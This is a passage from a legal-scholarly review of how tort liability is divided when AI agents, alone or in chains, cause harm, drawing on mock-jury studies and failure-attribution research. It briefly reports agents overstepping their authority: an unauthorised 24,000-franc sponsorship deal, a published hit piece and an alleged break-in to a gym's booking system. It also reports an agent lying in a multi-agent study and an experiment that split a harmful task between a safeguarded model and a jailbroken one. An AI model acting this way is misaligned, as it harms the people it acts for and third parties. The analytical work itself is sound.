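The third phase tested whether jurors change their findings once they know about such limits. A third of the participants learned only rules under which payments vary gradually with fault. The rest learned one rule with a sharp cut-off, such as contributory negligence or a bar at 50%. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that people told about a cut-off would shift their findings to the side of it that favoured the victim.

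Participants rarely crossed the cut-off. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments when they knew about it, and in 3 of 131 when they did not. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but for all four together, the chance of ending on the victim's side rose by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Some of the crossings look deliberate. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the figure that made it liable for the whole award, and justified this by assuming a promise of data safety that was not in the case. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, calling it "a small adjustment". None of the participants who explained a crossing mentioned the money.

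The test was weak for some rules. Only 14 of the 58 judgments by people who learned about contributory negligence had initially given the victim 1% to 20% of the blame, the range where a change to zero seemed most likely. Participants also did not know whether the user could pay, so they had less reason to raise the deployer's share.

Real verdicts suggest a larger effect. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) analysed jury findings from nearly a thousand negligence suits. In states where victims cannot recover damages if their share of the fault exceeds a limit, juries were much less likely to put more than 50% of the fault on the victim, and more likely to choose exactly 50% or slightly less. Juries in most of those states learn what the limit does. However, lawyers there also have reason to turn away or settle cases in which the client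 would probably exceed the limit, which could explain part of the pattern. The experiment avoids that problem by assigning the rules at random, but its participants never met an injured person.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI who together cause an indivisible harm. The victim could then collect from the deployer when jurors had shifted blame to a user who could not pay. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally make careless defendants pay only their own shares but treat some pollution cases differently. They accept that the rule could burden small companies and slow their work.

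The proposal would solve only part of the problem. The participant in the table had also raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%, so under joint liability the victim would collect $75,000 instead of the $90,000 allowed by the first benchmark. The proposal also covers only unintentional conduct, so it would not make the deployer of the cooling agent pay the saboteur's share. The claim that jurors would not abuse the rule is based on a small experiment whose results don't rule out a moderate effect.

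### The nearest human

The fear that blame will fall on the wrong person is older than generative AI. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compared human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a key tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish feared that the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 would be blamed in the same way.

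*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the crumple zone idea to companies that put a "human in the loop", which can shift liability to users and contractors. The crumple zone matters less in a tort claim when that human is an employee, because the employer must pay the employee's share. Users, contractors and victims have no employer in the case to pay theirs.

Early experiments gave mixed support to the idea. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked participants about cars driven jointly by a human and a machine. When both drivers failed to prevent a death, participants blamed the machine less than the human. When two humans or two machines shared the driving, participants blamed both about equally. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers,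 regardless of how difficult the situation was. People may therefore blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone, but blame the human more when the two share control. The jury in the Autopilot case fits this pattern, since it put 67% of the blame on the driver, but he had plainly been careless.

A more recent paper, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), supports the second half of that explanation. It reports four experiments with about 1,800 people, in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. The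 researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, but the result appeared in all four experiments.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to autonomy. They argue that people see the AI as working within limits that others set, so they treat the human as the one who could have chosen differently. That would also explain an apparently opposite result. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants judged a legal decision that a human and an AI system had made together. As the AI's role grew from low to high, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. A deployer that wants to blame a user would therefore stress how much control the user had, and the user would argue that they had little.

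Jurors are especially likely to blame a person who overrules an AI system that turns out to be right. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed although an AI system had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty if he read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if he had also read it before the warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which people judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI had found.

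Following an AI's advice can make a doctor seem more reasonable, depending on what the AI recommended. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose after the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who followed the advice scored 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it scored 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor followed the advice made little difference.

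### When a person orders the harm

Few experiments involve a human wrongdoer who acts before the AI system. The most useful one, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), uses a scenario in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants scored each party separately from 0 to 100, so the scores need not add up to 100 as shares of fault would.

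When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the system to make money and it had chosen to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. Participants placed most of the blame on a user who had planned the crime, even though the AI had acted last.

Another experiment added a developer whose own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but who released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants still blamed the malicious user most, but they gave the developer a blame score of 78 and the AI 49. They also thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the harm. If jurors react the same way, they will blame a developer that ignored its own tests even when a user acted maliciously.

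When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did so, participants gave the human about 87 and the AI 57. Jurors may likewise blame the person more than the chatbot when families sue over chatbots that allegedly encouraged violence, although a vulnerable teenager is likely to get more sympathy than a bank robber.

The description of the system also affects the result. When the researchers presented the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding the developer also reduced the user's scores but hardly changed the AI's. A user's lawyer would therefore want jurors to see every company and component in the chain.

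None of these experiments involves a criminal who deceives an AI agent from outside, as in the cold-store case. Nguyen and colleagues' kidnapping case includes a criminal, but participants could not assign him any fault. In many states, a real jury could assign a share of the fault to the missing scammer, which would probably reduce everyone else's share.

### What online mock jurors can show

Random assignment makes these experiments good at showing whether a particular fact changes people's judgments. Participants judged the radiologist more favorably because of the second reading of the scan, since nothing else differed between the two versions. The experiments are much worse at predicting what percentage of the blame a deployer would receive in court.

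Jurors in a real trial may divide the blame differently from participants in an experiment, partly because researchers settle the facts in advance. The participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment read that the deployer could easily have made the system ask before deleting files. In a trial, the two sides would call experts to dispute that claim, and the verdict might depend on whom the jury believed. The experiment also asked participants to give the AI a percentage first, which a court would not do. This may have made them think of the AI's share as something they had to reassign.

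Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on Prolific, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. The remaining participants therefore probably understood the rules better than an ordinary jury would.

Real jurors also deliberate, and *Mock Jurors’ Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a review of criminal cases, reports that researchers regard using mock jurors who do not deliberate as one of the greatest threats to jury research. However, *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites evidence that at most 15% of jurors change their minds during deliberation, and *Perceptions of Multiple Perpetrator Rape in the Courtroom* quotes the scholar Shari Diamond's view that individual responses generally predict what juries decide.

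That reassurance comes mainly from research on verdicts with two possible outcomes. Jurors who must agree on percentages can compromise. If one wants 20% for the deployer and another wants 60%, they might settle on a figure neither would have chosen. If a few jurors know that 51% would make the deployer pay everything, they could also persuade the rest.

The form of the question also affects verdicts. *Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) tested civil defamation cases on 267 people who decided alone and 292 who deliberated in groups. In both experiments, people who only chose a winner were more likely to favour the claimant than people who had to answer a series of factual questions. Courts that divide fault by percentage usually ask such questions, and a judge's wording could affect who gets the blame when an AI system causes harm.

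## Who answers for which agent when several AI agents act in turn?

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, so when several agents are involved it has to identify the person or company behind each one. This is easiest when one company runs them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes that setting from shared platforms, where several organisations follow common rules, and from the open internet, where agents interact with unknown parties and no central authority governs them. The further a company's agents move from its own systems, the fewer of the necessary precautions the company can take alone.

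### One company's agents

Suppose the cold store replaces its single agent with a team. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, assigns one sub-agent to check the stock and another to run the cooling. The stock sub-agent misreads a delivery record and reports that the store is empty. The cooling shuts off and the medicines spoil.

The customer can sue the deployer without knowing which sub-agent went wrong, because the deployer runs all of them and has a storage contract with the customer. The customer can argue that the deployer was careless to let any chain of software cut the cooling without checking the shelves. A claim against a developer is harder, because the sub-agents may run on models from different companies and the customer would have to show which developer was careless.

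*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) connects such cases to two established kinds of negligence. Someone who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, and someone who fails to monitor an agent may be liable for negligent supervision. Gabison and Xian put the deployer's choice of the orchestrator under negligent selection, and the orchestrator's choice of sub-agents mostly under negligent supervision. The deployer therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it never chose the stock sub-agent. It owes more supervision when the stakes are higher, and Gabison and Xian expect more for an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials than for one that books a holiday.

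Supervision becomes harder as agents multiply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which often disappear when their task ends, from copies that persist and take on work of their own. A manager who cannot keep up with one agent has to answer for all of them. If a company lets an agent create others without limit, the failure to set a limit may itself be careless. When the orchestrator hands work to an existing agent, perhaps another company's, it matters whether anyone authorised the handover.

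### Agency law without a consenting agent

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has rules about delegation. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act for him and under his control, and the other consents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software cannot give this consent. The requirement that both parties be capable of having legal rights and obligations is a further obstacle, as Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents*. He therefore uses agency law as a source of ideas for governing AI agents and does not apply it to them directly.

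Some rules of agency law are useful for AI agents. A human agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach the principal. By analogy, a deployer that approved only its own sub-agents has not approved a handover to someone else's. But a human agent also answers to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. An orchestrator cannot, so that responsibility has to pass to the deployer.

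Vicarious liability normally covers only employees, and whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor depends largely on how far the hirer controls the way the work is done. Kolt warns that, if applied to AI agents, this distinction could reward companies for controlling them less. But under agency law a principal is also liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, so a company that leaves its agents uncontrolled gives the victim a ground for suing it.

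Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the agent, and it is often unclear what would count as negligence in an AI system. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made the answer up, a court might compare it to a professional who invents facts. If it took the answer from a database its developer attached, the court would have to ask whether it was reasonable for the model to trust its developer. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd if the model's reasonable trust let the developer escape liability.

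The same puzzle would arise at every handover in a team of agents, and comparing error rates does not solve it. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a general assistant that runs a house malfunctions and the house burns down. No human does exactly that job. A court could compare the assistant with systems built on the same model, systems doing the same task or whole teams of agents, and the result could depend on which it chose. This strengthens his case for judging the company's care rather than the system's.

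### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao keeps more of the older doctrines. He classifies cases by how a person and an AI system divided the planning, and matches each arrangement to rules that courts already use for people. His categories are pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and he subdivides collaborative planning by who follows whom.

| Interaction | Existing doctrine | Who would usually answer |
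|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls each step | Defective products and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning: the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, and the user if he controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Collaborative planning: the person acts on the system's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, the developer or both, depending on what the system disclosed about its reliability |
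| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer |

"Frolic and detour" comes from cases about employees who stray from their work. An employer is normally liable if a delivery driver crashes on a short detour to buy lunch, but not if he has abandoned his round for a trip of his own. Yao compares an agent that drops its user's aim to the driver who abandons his round. On this view, the user is not liable, and the developer answers for failing to make the agent check that it was still doing what the user wanted.

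The court classifies a case by examining the step that caused the harm. It asks whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of sub-goals and actions connects that goal to the step, and whether the agent's permissions covered the step. It also asks whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation. A step that served the user's goal is collaborative planning even if the means were unauthorised. If nothing connects the step to the goal, it is drift. A missing confirmation is evidence of poor design but does not decide the category.

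The comparisons are looser than they appear in the table. When the law frees the customer of a human contractor from liability, or the employer of a driver who strayed from the job, the victim can still sue the contractor or the driver. Yao has to substitute the developer for the contractor or driver, although it was neither. The developer's liability depends on its own careless or defective design, and strict liability also requires a court to accept that the software is a product.

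### The sponsor, the hit piece and the fitness class

Yao applies the framework to a March 2026 report in the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

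Yao classes the case as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a way of getting to Davos. Asking for meetings does not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable if the agent had no spending cap and no confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent power to make contracts.

That divides the loss, but a court would first have to decide whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs at all. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Under agency law, an unauthorised deal binds a principal whose own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had authority. The agent's own claim to have authority is not enough. If courts applied the same rule to software, the sponsorship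 would bind Heyneman only if something he had done suggested that the agent could spend his money.

In February 2026 a software maintainer named Shambaugh reported that a coding agent had written and published a personalised "hit piece" about him after he rejected its contribution to a project. The person running the agent had reportedly let it find bugs, respond to other programmers and blog with little instruction, and had not read the post before it appeared.

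Yao divides this incident into stages, treating the operator's original instructions as collaborative planning. The agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, and publishing it without review raised the question of collaborative planning again. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer may be liable if the system allowed such posts without review.

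The stages matter because the operator would not be responsible for harm caused by drift, but might be responsible for harm caused by collaborative planning. A court would probably give most weight to publication, since an unpublished draft could not have damaged Shambaugh's reputation. He would also need a suitable legal claim. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so harsh opinions about his judgement would not be enough.

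Yao does not discuss the Australian booking agent that allegedly hacked a gym's software. By his questions, this is clearly collaborative planning, since the user wanted a place in a full class and the break-in got him one. He would probably not be liable, because he did not choose the method. The case against him would be stronger if he had told the agent to get him in by any means, because a full class leaves few lawful ways in. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should bear a share if their choices contributed.

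The customer who lost her place has little to sue for. The gym could give her a refund or another class, and would then have its own claim for the cost of repairing its system.

All these examples involve one person and one agent. Yao says of systems with several agents only that the record of delegation and messages will become more complicated, but deciding who is responsible also becomes harder. If an agent also handled the gym's bookings, and had been talked into cancelling the other customer's place, two people would have set two different goals. Answering Yao's questions could establish whether each agent had stayed within its own user's instructions, but not which company should have prevented the result.

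### An error that grows as agents pass it on

Suppose the stock agent belongs to a logistics firm and the cooling agent to the cold store. The stock agent wrongly reports that the store is empty, and the cooling agent acts on the report. The logistics firm may be liable to the customer for its own negligence, and the cold store for acting on the report without checking it. Their contract may then decide which company finally bears the loss.

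Gabison and Xian think courts will find it hard to measure how much each agent contributed to the harm. Where the causes cannot be separated, they expect courts to hold each party liable for the full harm, though many states limit a defendant's liability to its own percentage of fault. They recommend that providers agree by contract in advance how to divide liability.

In longer chains, agents can become confident in what began as a small mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents that reuse each other's output, so that an early error appears to be confirmed when it is repeated and the group reaches a false consensus. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents that each held part of the evidence could work out the facts together, but not when one with a key piece lied. Honest agents could go on repeating the false evidence after the liar had left. Adding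 observers with no evidence of their own reduced agreement on the wrong answer but left the group uncertain rather than correct.

Small error rates also add up. If ten agents each pass on a report correctly 99% of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes, the final report is wrong nearly one time in ten. A company that built the whole chain has to justify that failure rate, but if ten companies own one agent each, each can say that its own 1% was reasonable.

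A failure that spreads through well-behaved agents can still have a proximate cause in tort law, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) contends that it has none. The risk of a false stock report is that somebody will act on it, so goods that spoil as a result are within that risk however many agents relayed the report. The companies whose agents relayed it are harder to hold liable, because relaying a plausible report may not be careless. Proof is a more serious difficulty when nobody can establish where the error began.

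### Losing money but not property

Agents that trade or negotiate mostly cause purely financial losses. The economic-loss rule bars many negligence claims for such losses, including the claim by the steamboat's hirers in *Robins Dry Dock*.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's inaccurate accounts, and a lender who relied on them lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because any number of people can rely on a careless statement, and the court did not want accountants to owe unlimited damages to people they had no dealings with.

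Suppose a data company's agent wrongly reports a shortage of a medicine, and a pharmacy's purchasing agent reads the report and overpays by $40,000. If the pharmacy has no contract with the data company, it probably has no ordinary negligence claim. But if another false report by the same agent led a cold store to switch off its cooling, the owner of the spoiled goods could sue the data company, even if the company was equally careless in both cases.

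There are several exceptions. Many business agents will trade under a contract, which may promise accurate information. A claim for negligent misrepresentation may succeed if the data company supplied the report to guide the pharmacy, or a small group that included it, and the pharmacy justifiably relied on the report. A few courts allow broader claims. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court let an airline sue for lost business after a chemical leak forced it to leave its terminal, because the airline was an especially foreseeable victim.

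Fraud is also an exception, but it fits AI agents badly because it generally requires someone who knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If a selling agent invents a rival bid and no human knows, it is doubtful that anyone has committed fraud. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty on developers would cover that lie, but would not obviously cover an honest mistake, such as a customer-service agent offering a price its company never intended. He thinks neither contract nor agency law seems to bind the business in that case, and raises the possibility of a further duty on the developer. The Canadian tribunal that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's advice was more willing to hold the business responsible.

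### Agents that act in concert

When people pursue a wrong together, each can be liable for all of it. Section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives three grounds:

- the defendant commits a tort together with another person or under a common design with him;
- the defendant knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives him substantial assistance or encouragement;
- the defendant gives substantial assistance towards a wrongful result, and its own conduct, taken separately, breaches a duty to the victim.

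In *Simmons v. Homatas*, an Illinois case that Yao cites, a club threw out a very drunk customer and had his car brought to the door. He drove off and caused a fatal crash. The courts treated the club's assistance as enough to let the victims' families sue it.

Suppose two ticket resellers' agents flood a theatre's booking site together and crash it. If the companies told their agents to cooperate, they had a common design. If one company saw what was happening and kept supplying its rival's agent with accounts, it gave knowing assistance. Either is a basis for liability in concert, and the apportionment Restatement then makes each participant answerable for the others' shares. If the jury puts 30% of the fault on each reseller, the theatre could collect the whole 60% from either, even in a state where defendants normally pay only their own percentage.

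If neither company knew, the messages between the agents are not an agreement between the companies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* similarly argues that when collusion emerges between agents, the law cannot attribute the intent to anyone. The theatre would then have to show that each company was careless, for instance in setting no limit on its agent's requests.

A person can also cause harm by combining agents that are relatively safe on their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a capable model refused harmful requests, while a weaker model with its safeguards broken accepted them but lacked the skill to carry them out. Each model wrote the requested vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. Splitting the work between them raised the success rate to 43%. A criminal who did this would be liable for all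 the resulting harm. The developers would not have acted in concert with him merely by offering the models he combined.

The platforms where agents meet are in a similar position. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing their ordinary services to the group behind it. Gabison and Xian expect a platform's exposure to liability to grow with its control. They cite *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the court held that a company could be liable for promoting its software as a way to infringe copyright.

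### When nobody was careless

Some harms may come from agents that each worked as intended. Hammond and colleagues discuss pricing software that appears to have raised profit margins at German petrol stations in places where competing stations used it. Drivers paid more, though the stations didn't need to agree on prices. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that several agents could each carry out a harmless step in making a dangerous chemical. In theory, even agents that faithfully serve people with very similar goals can together produce a disastrous result.

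If every company took reasonable care, negligence law leaves such losses with the people who suffered them. The problem is worse when many people each lose a small amount. A driver who paid a little extra for petrol has a claim too small to bring alone, and may be unable to show that the software raised the price on any particular day.

Agent-to-agent platforms could make this more common. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has claimed more than a million registered accounts. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an agent might pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, and that nobody could then trace its conduct to any one person's choices.

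*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes corporate law as a model, because a firm answers as a single legal entity for what its employees do together. The comparison works for a team of agents assembled by one company, which the victim can already sue. It is much weaker when strangers' agents happen to interact, since no single company assembled them and no common fund exists to pay the victim. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts might treat multi-agent systems as a risky activity and impose strict liability if these systems harm outsiders too often.

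Conduct that was reasonable at first can also become careless. Once companies know that a certain kind of pricing agent tends to push up prices, or that certain agents crash a market when they interact, a company that releases another such agent without safeguards can no longer claim the result was unexpected.

### Care towards other people's agents

A company that lets its agent deal with others' agents owes reasonable care in those dealings too, which includes finding out who is behind the other agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents trigger one another's behaviour, and that agents do not reliably act as if they answer to their owners. In February 2026, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative that prioritises common standards for agent identity, authorisation and security.

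An agent may really belong to a maintenance firm and still have no authority to order a shutdown. The agent's own claim to that authority does not prove it, so a careful company would check with the firm or rely on limits to the agent's authority that the firm had published in advance.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a forged order. Companies whose AI agents regularly trade with each other could make similar agreements, which would settle many disputes that negligence law handles badly.

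Yao would have an agent describe any high-risk act and get its user's confirmation before going ahead. High-risk acts include those that are financially material, irreversible or likely to affect outsiders. For the Davos sponsorship, a message asking whether to spend 24,000 francs would have been enough. An agent that also had to confirm every routine purchase, such as printer paper, would be useless.

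*When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from repeated claims and check whether sources are independent. In the cold store, three agents that all report an empty building may have copied the same mistaken record. A weight sensor or a camera would be better evidence than a fourth agent's report. Checking a sensor or camera costs little compared with $100,000 of medicines, so a jury could easily find it careless not to.

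The same standard applies to the victim. If the pharmacy's agent accepted the false report of a shortage without comparing any other prices, the data company could argue that the pharmacy's reliance on the report was not justifiable, which would defeat the misrepresentation claim. If the claim survived, the pharmacy's carelessness could still reduce its award.

What a company can reasonably check depends on where its agent works. On a shared platform, the operator can verify identities and suspend agents that misbehave. On the open internet, a small business may have no reliable way to identify the agent it is dealing with. Reasonable care may then mean letting its own agent ask strangers for prices, but not pay them or act on their instructions until a person has checked.

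## Can anyone prove which agent or company caused the harm?

A company that failed to check another company's agent pays only if the claimant can prove that the failure helped cause the harm. Suppose again that a logistics firm's stock agent wrongly reports the cold store empty, and the store's own agent shuts off the cooling. The customer knows only that it delivered sound medicines and got ruined ones back, which is enough to start a claim against the store. To recover from the logistics firm or a developer, the customer must show that each of the following is more likely than not: the company's agent contributed to the shutdown, the company was careless, and reasonable care would have saved the medicines.

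### Why the evidence is often missing

The companies hold nearly all the evidence, including the agents' messages, instructions and permissions. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, but the demands must be proportionate to the case. A $100,000 claim may not justify paying experts to read thousands of messages from four companies.

Some of the evidence may not exist. Under the federal rules of procedure, a judge can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. The judge may tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never recorded its agents' messages will usually escape any penalty because it had no records to lose.

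Engineers often investigate a software fault by rerunning the program with the same inputs. That works less well for an agent built on a language model, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may act differently the second time. The developer may also have replaced the model, and the other agents and websites involved will have changed. The customer needs something like a rerun to satisfy the but-for test, which depends on what would have happened if one agent had behaved correctly.

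Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing records affect the search for the cause of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and used AI to look for the component and the step responsible. With complete records, their standard method found the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Losing the inputs lowered accuracy more than losing the description. In the cold store, a log of the cooling agent's outputs would show the shutdown command but not the stock report that prompted it.

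Rerunning the systems from the suspected error raised the success rate for identifying the faulty step to only 33%, even though the researchers had preserved the systems for that purpose. Few claimants would have a preserved system to rerun.

### Using AI to find the faulty step

Engineers who build teams of agents also need to know which agent went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating this search, which they called automated failure attribution. Their dataset, Who&When, contains records of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems for particular tasks, and the remaining runs came from one hand-built team of five agents. The tasks were real-world questions that required skills such as searching the web.

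Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, and they settled these by discussion.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the same errors. It was best at naming the agent when it saw the whole record at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the step when it saw the record one step at a time until it spotted a mistake, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the hand-built team's longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

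Results on the same 184 runs have improved greatly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported one of the best, identifying the agent at fault in 72.3% of runs and the step at fault in 52.7%. Its method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then picks out suspicious steps and traces their effects. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*, another left the film out of its comparison, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the comparison rather than to the retrieval or the final answer.

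Stronger models also do better without such help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several models to find the error. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the hand-built team's runs but the right step in only 36%. On the shorter runs, it identified the right agent in 67% and the right step in 51%.

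Finding the decisive error in a long run is still difficult. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, assembled 1,140 failed runs in which that error typically came 48 steps before the end. Their best method identified the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs and the exact step in 24.1%. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, did about as well on the same runs, which averaged 156 steps. Their better result was 36% even when they counted any answer within five steps of the error as correct. An agent that had run a store for months would leave a far longer record.

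Some much higher scores are misleading because researchers planted the errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the faulty step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors but in 27.1% of a set of failures that occurred naturally.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that planting an error in an agent's run can leave clues to the error's location. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

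These error rates would matter in court, because a federal judge deciding whether jurors may hear an expert's method can consider how often it is wrong. A method that names the right agent 72% of the time may still fall short of the "more likely than not" standard, since that figure is an average over question-answering tasks and may not hold for a cold store. Accuracy in finding the exact step in long runs is far too low to prove a case. The tools are more useful for telling an expert which few messages to read first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar limit inside companies, where software may suggest the likely cause but a named person should decide which organisation is responsible.

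### Why the decisive step is not legal fault

Even a tool that always found the decisive error would not identify who is liable. The definition of a decisive error resembles the but-for test, but it includes only the earliest such error. In law, every party whose carelessness was a factual and proximate cause of the harm can be liable.

Researchers also define the responsible step in different ways. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that should have caught an earlier mistake, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the point where a run first went off course, which may come before the step whose correction would have saved the run. In the cold store case, the first definition could point to the store, whose agent was supposed to check, and the second to the logistics firm, whose agent misread the delivery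 record. A court could hold both companies liable instead of choosing one.

Sometimes no single step explains the failure. In *VERSE* (2026), researchers planted faults in runs that had succeeded. Two faults together caused 81% of the runs to fail, more than either fault did alone.

An agent's mistake does not prove that its company was careless. If the logistics firm had tested its stock agent thoroughly and the agent still misread one record in 100,000, the misreading could be the decisive error even though the firm took reasonable care. A company can also be careless when its agent makes no mistake. If the cooling agent followed its instructions exactly, but the store's managers had carelessly decided months earlier not to install a weight sensor, the log would contain no mistake by the agent.

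### Measuring degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have also tried to measure how much each party contributed to an outcome. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

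Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

Suppose three companies' agents review the mistaken order to shut off the cooling, and all three approve it. Their scores depend on how many objections were needed to stop the shutdown.

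| Objections needed to stop the shutdown | Other agents that must change (k) | Each agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 |

If one objection was enough to save the medicines, each agent could have saved them by itself, so each bears full responsibility. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a loss. They add up to 1 in the last row only by coincidence.

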